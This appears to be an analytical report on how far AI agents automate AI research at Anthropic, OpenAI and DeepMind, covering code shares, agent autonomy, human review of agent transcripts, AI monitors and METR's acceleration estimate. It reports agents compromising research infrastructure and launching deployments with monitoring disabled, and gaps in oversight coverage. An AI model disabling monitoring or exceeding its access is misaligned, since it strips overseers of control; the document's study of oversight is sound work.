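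These percentages measure who wrote the lines of code. If an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run keeps slowing down and then asks Claude for a fix, every line of the fix counts as Claude's. The percentages also don't show that people write less code than they used to. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Many engineers do write less, and Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months. But most of the change in the percentage could come from extra code that nobody would have written before.

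OpenAI measures time instead. It reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. By November the ratio had risen to 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, counting the time of agents that other agents started. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to 24.8 hours of running time. A researcher could reach that by keeping four agents busy for a little over six hours. The figure measures running time, so it does not show that the agents did three days' worth of a person's research. An agent that takes three hours to find a bug adds far more to the total than one that finds it in a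 minute, so the ratio could fall as agents get better.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that made up the difference. Researchers had apparently begun taking these problems to AI agents. The agents still needed a good deal of help with longer jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's November figures, that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

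### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic has also used Epoch AI's automation levels to estimate how independently Claude works. As of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, which puts roughly two thirds at "AI collaborates" itself, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

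The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the automation levels.

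This method can only find work that left a written trace. An agent's work nearly always leaves a record, but if two researchers agree in conversation to abandon an idea, that decision may never appear in the sample. The 26% is therefore probably somewhat too high as a share of all the work. Using Claude to judge Claude's independence could introduce an error in either direction, and having people rate a few hundred of the same tasks would be a fairly easy way to check.

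METR, an outside organization, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data and staff interviews, and came to a similar conclusion about full autonomy. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders can't check the reasoning in much detail because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

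In the summary of their report, Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the 26% that companies are increasingly handing "important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions" to agents. The figure does not support this, because when AI leads a task, a person still makes the initial request, supervises and approves the output. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why a model does badly on a benchmark has chosen the question, even if the agent chooses every step of the investigation.

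Pistillo and colleagues are more careful in the body of the same report, where they call decision-making the least advanced part of Handoff and say that people still set the higher-level directions. In a footnote, they suggest that "AI leads" plausibly means people no longer have to make the granular decisions on the way to a goal. That reading is justified, and it matters even without the stronger one, because small decisions about method can determine a result. An agent might also lead a safety assessment by running the tests and drafting the report that an executive signs. But a total for all AI R&D does not show whether safety assessments are among the tasks that Claude leads.

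The Anthropic project in which agents outperformed two human researchers, published in April 2026, shows how people and AI can divide large and small decisions. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, shared their findings and tried again, for a combined 800 hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic describes setting the direction as people's only meaningful role, but it was still a large one because the scoring rules determined what the agents were trying to achieve.

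To see whether its agents are taking over such decisions, OpenAI sorted their output by kind of work. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total between January and August. This is weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because agents could make every important one and planning would still be a tiny share of what they wrote. An instruction as short as "Drop the second idea and double the budget for the third" might take thousands of lines of code to carry out. OpenAI's direct statement that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is more informative.

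### Checking the agents' work

People review less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents inside these companies, according to the summary by Pistillo and colleagues. Their estimate for Anthropic combines three figures that the company published in two places:

1. Anthropic's monitoring system, which is itself AI, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. A transcript is the record of what an agent did in a session.
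2. The flagged transcripts are about one or two in every thousand. If they are two in a thousand, there are 50 million transcripts a week, and if they are one in a thousand, there are 100 million.
3. People read about 50 transcripts a week, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flagged ones.

People therefore read between one in two million and one in a million, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. The 0.01% figure is a deliberately cautious upper limit that also covers OpenAI. OpenAI's account of its own monitoring from March 2026 implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions reached human review.

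The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in which dedicated staff look for harmful or suspicious behaviour after it has happened. The biggest omission is ordinary code review, in which an engineer reads a proposed change before the company merges it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck on Anthropic's output, which would be very unlikely if people looked at only one piece of work in a million.

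The estimate also leaves out researchers who watch their own agents, correct them halfway through and read their reports, which probably happens a lot. In a study of its workforce that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Some of that waiting no doubt happened after people had gone home, but the figure doesn't fit well with the idea that agents work almost unobserved. Later in their report, Pistillo and colleagues describe the 0.01% more accurately, as the share that reaches "dedicated human safety review".

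AI has also taken over part of ordinary code review. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it would be a poor replacement because it would have missed the other two thirds.

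Anthropic has not published how long its engineers spend reviewing each code change, or how often they reject one. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading changes would need eight hours to read eight times as much code at the same speed. In documentation for a model released in February 2026, Anthropic warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

Another AI system checks agents' actions before they take effect. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 this system examined more than a billion agent decisions at Anthropic and blocked about one in every 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. If the safety team read only about 50 transcripts a week, the system must have blocked almost all of these actions without anyone on the team reading the transcript.

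Reading a tiny share of the transcripts can be reasonable. If one transcript in a thousand contained something serious, people who read 50 at random would have only a 5% chance of seeing a serious case that week. Letting AI choose the 50 most worrying transcripts should work far better if it ranks them well. If it doesn't, the serious cases remain unread among the other 99,950 flagged transcripts, or among the tens of millions that it never flagged.

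Nobody has published a test of how well automatic monitoring and human review work together. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors by inserting bad behaviour into real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic said in August that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The share of serious problems that reaches a person is therefore unknown, and it matters much more than the share of transcripts that people read.

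Human review could also become overloaded. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take reviewers 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. The example is a little unrealistic, because the monitors already produce 100,000 flags in a normal week, nearly all of which other AI systems handle, and a company would surely assign more people in an emergency. But it shows how heavily the present arrangement depends on AI to choose which flags people review.

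### Approving major decisions

Both companies say that people still make the most consequential decisions. At OpenAI, people decide whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues report that, across the leading companies, decisions of this kind remain with senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and "responsible scaling officers", who oversee a company's safety policy.

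People at OpenAI used this power in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after agents had compromised some of the company's research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a training service. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it further restricted work with Astra after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power going to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that about 85% of the freed computing power went to experiments with other models.

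Neither company has published a full list of decisions it will never delegate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote as Anthropic's chief science officer that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This is a clear commitment in principle, but it does not specify which approvals the oversight would involve. In a document filed for its sale of shares in November, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more AI R&D, but it did not specify which ones.

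A company's policy does not show who made a decision in practice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from OpenAI that the company's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. They think weakening the oversight of agents is one of the decisions a company might reserve for people. A company could accurately rate every task in Epoch AI's catalogue of AI R&D tasks and still miss such cases, because the catalogue includes choosing the next experiment and committing a large amount of computing power to a project, but not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

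### What the averages can hide

Anthropic's 26% is an average, so it can hide a line of research that is much more automated than the rest. The figure would be the same whether Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects and none in the others.

The difference matters most if one of the projects that AI leads throughout aims to improve the agents themselves. The improved agents would then do the next round of that project, with very little human work to slow them down, while anyone looking only at the company's average would think people were closely involved.

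Anthropic's finding that no measured part of its work was fully autonomous makes it less likely that any project ran without human work, but doesn't rule it out. The 15,000 tasks average about 40 for each of the 378 narrowest categories. If Anthropic rated whole categories, such a project could have been in the same category as dozens of tasks in which people did a great deal. The sample was also from July. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August, so a project that needed close direction in the summer might not have needed it by December.

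OpenAI's ratio of agents' time to people's time has a similar weakness. If nine researchers each use one agent-workday a day and the tenth uses 22, the average is 3.1. The first nine could probably follow what their agents were doing, but the tenth would have 176 hours of agents' work to check every day. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that its researchers differ this much. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, while the top 10% used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen.

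The agents' abilities are just as uneven. In OpenAI's November results, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to produce answers). A company that delegated work wherever agents did well could stop assigning people to watch training runs long before it trusted agents with inference code. But at a 79% success rate, about one check in five would still go wrong, and there might be no one assigned to catch the errors.

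## What counts as success when AI does research and engineering

A company can give most of its coding to AI agents without making much faster progress, so the share of work it delegates doesn't show whether the delegation has succeeded. Success could mean that people produce more, that agents finish the tasks people give them, that agents match skilled people on the same work, or that the company's AI improves faster. A company can do very well by one standard and poorly by another.

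### More output

Output is the easiest kind of success to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled their number of pull requests (proposed code changes), and the share later reversed did not rise.

The share of changes that are reversed is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because people usually reverse a change when something is wrong with it. But the firm had given its developers a numerical target, and a developer can raise the count by splitting one large change into two small ones. If the share of reversals stayed the same, the firm also had about twice as many reversals to deal with. Neither the number of changes nor the share reversed shows whether the changes were worth making.

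The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A team with these results has gained something, though probably much less than its programmers would guess.

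Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done before. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so it did not save four years of wages.

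In AI research, the nearest equivalent of a release may be a finished experiment. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. Use of coding agents grew over the same period, but so did OpenAI's computing power, which increased a lot. As eWeek points out, this makes it hard to tell how much of the rise in experiments came from the agents. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments also may not learn twice as much.

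### Amdahl's law

One reason for the gap between coding activity and releases is that someone also has to design the software, test it, review it and decide that it is ready, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and the resulting formula is now called Amdahl's law.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work ten times as fast. Those 90 hours become 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 hours. That is about 5.3 times as fast (100/19).

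To get the general formula, let p be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. If the project originally took one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p/s for the rest, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, that limit is 10, because the other ten hours would remain even if AI did its part instantly.

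Those ten hours were a tenth of the original project but are more than half of the 19-hour version. Doubling the AI's speed would now save only four and a half hours, while halving the human part would save five. OpenAI expects that in its own research, too, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

With the software figures, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would produce a 1.3-fold increase in releases if coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8-fold figure comes from the largest increase (180%), not a typical one.

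Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same and that its parts happen one after another. In practice, people change what they do. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one researcher told METR that people at Anthropic test many more ideas with AI. Coding up a single idea there used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. The formula doesn't count the value of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, or the new work that AI creates, such as checking what the agents did.

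### Completed tasks

OpenAI's 46% completion rate for tasks that take a researcher two to four hours covers only tasks that researchers delegated to agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers presumably keep some of the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rate for all research tasks of that length would be lower.

A system that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and she checks the agent's attempt in 20 minutes, then does the task herself the 54% of the time that the agent fails. She spends just under two hours on average, a saving of about a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to slightly more than three hours and she would do better without the agent. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long it takes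 to check an attempt.

Success rates also depend on who judges success. OpenAI uses an AI classifier and leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks are probably not typical, because research often produces results that nobody is sure about. Anthropic uses a Claude model and a stricter rule, counting a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. By this rule, Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' rates are not comparable because OpenAI's rule allows people to step in, which they did in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

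When an agent succeeds with human steering, whether it has replaced a researcher depends on what the steering contributed. Suppose an agent completes a task that would take a researcher six hours, and a researcher steps in three times for ten minutes each. The company has saved five and a half hours of a researcher's time. If this happened on every task, the company could do the same work with far fewer researchers, but it would still need some.

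The time a person spends is also a poor measure of how much she contributes. In the invented mathematics project, the researcher would need ten seconds to tell an agent about the leaked benchmark problems, and if she didn't, the agent would report an exaggerated lead. Another researcher might interrupt an agent for half an hour to change the colours on a chart.

A company that wants to save labour should measure how much human time it spends on each result it accepts, including time spent on failures. If it wants to replace researchers, it should count a task as a success only when agents finish it without help, and include tasks that nobody currently delegates among those it measures.

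Some individual cases come close to the stricter standard. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

### Matching people on the same work

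A more direct test is to give people and AI the same problem. For each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is superhuman at this task, where success is a single number that a program can measure after every attempt.

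Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one was more open-ended. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would close half the gap. The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week.

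The agents worked a combined 800 hours, while two people would work about 80 in an ordinary week. They also used about $18,000 of computing, which may not be cheaper than paying two researchers for a week. Nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved in ten weeks, and two people are a very small sample. Still, the difference in results is large, and a company that can run many agents at once gets its answer sooner.

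The poor transfer to production-scale models is a bigger reservation. Hundreds of hours of trying to raise one score can produce a method that exploits peculiarities of the test. Methods that people develop on small models often fail on large ones too, so a fair comparison would also test how well the two researchers' method transferred. The agents succeeded by the standard of the score, but the project achieved much less if success means a method that Anthropic can use on its real models.

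### Research judgment

People chose the problem and how to score it in both of these comparisons. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in research judgment, which researchers often call research taste. There have been several attempts to measure it.

Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

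Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because it picked moments at which the researchers had chosen badly. Suppose a model and a researcher each make a poor choice one time in five, independently of each other. At the moments when the researcher chose poorly, the model would choose well 80% of the time. By that reasoning, a model with a 64% win rate could have worse judgment than the researcher. The assumption of independence is too simple, since a moment that confuses a person may also confuse a model. A fair comparison needs a control sample of moments chosen without regard to how they turned out, including many at which the researcher chose well. The 129 moments are better suited to comparing one model with another, and on that comparison the improvement was substantial.

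*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compares models with experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with both starting from the same point. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so a model can't score well merely by writing better code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours have passed.

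At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt set the standard for that task. Research taste here means how little computing power someone needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours and a model reached the same score in 20, the model would have twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

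The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The best of two or three experts may also fall well short of the best researcher at an AI company. Sherburn reports that this measure of taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A measure based on the final score shows no such change and has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The recent models therefore reach the experts' level much sooner, but their final results have not started improving faster.

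TasteVal also sets the research problem in advance. To test how well models choose between projects, Anthropic developed TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers judged which one in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those judgments 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, a guesser would reach 60% about one time in 25, so this result is weak evidence that the model has any skill at choosing.

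In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals from them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches. Part of this gap may have little to do with judgment, because many of the 2026 papers were already under way in 2025 and their authors knew about them.

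TASTE and *IdeaTaste* both reward agreement with people, so a system with better judgment than any researcher could score badly. If it proposed an excellent experiment that nobody thought of in 2026, *IdeaTaste* would count it as a miss. A large AI company could run a better test by letting people and AI choose from the same list of proposals, running a random sample of each group's choices, and having assessors compare the results without knowing who chose what.

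Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research enormously without developing good judgment, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says setting directions is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow an overall speed-up of at most 20 times. But poorly chosen directions can waste the other 95% of the work, and the formula assumes that people set directions as well as before while overseeing 20 times as many projects.

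### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The other standards matter to an AI company mainly because meeting them might speed up progress overall. The best evidence on whether it does is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

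METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data and remove non-public information from the published text.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward.

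| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. Any such index also depends on assumptions about difficulty. An improvement from 90% to 95% on a benchmark may be small or huge, depending on how hard the last few tasks are. Different assumptions about this produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well, so the index alone is compatible with almost no acceleration.

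METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers' models. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before late 2025, which could exaggerate the contrast with later progress.

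Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, an important restriction because AI companies can most easily train and test their models on such tasks. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) omits the restriction from its opening sentence but includes it later.

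METR based its overall judgment on more than the index, but Anthropic's redactions hid most of METR's best evidence from readers. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it removed, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The hidden evidence doesn't settle the question either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

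METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than the index alone, because METR is an outside group with no financial stake in the answer and saw much more evidence than the public can. If Anthropic gave a second group the same access, readers would at least learn whether both groups drew the same conclusion from that evidence.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

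METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

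1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The cause is plausibly that AI is automating AI R&D, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

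That reading is reasonable, but the two comparisons differ slightly. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 25% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only 1.6 times the policy's baseline. The policy is also unclear about speedups that AI only partly causes. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Whether that satisfies the second condition depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly".

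The measurements are not precise enough for such distinctions. In a public report from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and said it was "plausible" that the company did exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

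Nobody can currently tell 1.8 from 2.2 with any confidence, so a company that waits for proof that it has crossed a threshold of 2 could be well past it before acting. The rule would work better if the company had to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show that progress was below it.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of its progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its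 recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors. AI can also contribute a great deal while progress continues at its old rate, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy ideas ran out. The situation may also have changed in the few weeks between the two statements. But the October report is better evidence on the speed of progress, because it referred to a measurement and the November interview did not.

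### Staff estimates and controlled trials

People inside the companies usually report much larger speed-ups than the overall figures show. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

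The polls cover only a person's own work, so they don't contradict a doubling of overall speed. By Amdahl's law, if the work that took about 55% of the original time became 12 times faster, the whole process would be twice as fast. Waiting for training runs could easily account for much of the other roughly 45%.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from an overall doubling to the speed-up in researchers' labour that would be needed to produce it:

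1. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the search for better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, the search must now go three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which they are equally important, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine.
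3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up in labour agrees quite well with the staff polls. But squaring also magnifies any error. If progress is split equally between computing power and better methods, METR's alternative estimates of 1.1 and 2.9 would imply labour speed-ups of about 1.4 and 23, even before the last step. Almost any staff estimate would fall within that range.

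People can also easily underestimate what a large labour speed-up would mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up strictly. Anthropic's AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. A researcher who writes code ten times as fast but thinks and talks at the usual speed falls well short. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

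Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. The number of projects probably rose less than eightfold, because people are likely to use more code per project now that code takes less effort to write. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and under all of them a researcher's total output more than doubled. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

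In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may use AI to do many more tasks that matter less, which could explain the difference. Looking back, the participants thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025.

From February to June 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that the tools made the developers about 20% slower. Yet even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The result is dated because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's agents, but it is still good evidence that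 skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 and later concluded that the data were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If, for example, AI tripled the speed of half of all developers and did nothing for the rest, and those it helped stayed away, the trial would find no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. The new data therefore probably understate the benefit of AI by an unknown amount.

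Companies can't make up for missing evidence with careless surveys. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence about the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

### Dividing the credit between people and AI

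The "share of the work done by AI" makes sense when people and AI do separate jobs, such as translating different chapters of a book. When each needs the other, their contributions can't be divided into shares, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part from its width and a part from its height. Removing either one then stops the work, even if the other also does additional tasks.

METR's guess of 80% has the same difficulty. Suppose AI alone would have made a company's progress 1.6 times as fast, new staff alone would have made it 1.25 times as fast, and the two effects multiply, so that progress doubles. AI's share of the increase can correctly be calculated as either 60% or 75%, depending on which effect is counted first. Counting AI first gives it 0.6 of the extra 1.0, while counting the new staff first gives them 0.25 and leaves 0.75 for AI.

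A more useful test is to imagine the company without AI or without people. This company's progress would fall from 2 to 1.25 times the old rate without AI, but it might stop altogether without people, no matter how much of the progress is credited to AI. A measure of AI's contribution to progress therefore cannot show how close a company is to not needing its researchers.

### The disputed CRISPR-like discovery

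A discovery in September 2026 raised the same question about a single result. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

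Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the agents did not copy the finding from the Copenhagen team's conversations. Mestre's point about guidance could still be right, because Anthropic's biologists could have known from their own expertise where to look.

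Who found the system first is a separate matter from how independently the agents worked. Even if people in Copenhagen had already found it, the agents could have rediscovered it independently, which would be equally impressive evidence of their ability. A new finding would show little autonomy if a biologist had told the agents which family of enzymes to examine and what pattern to look for.

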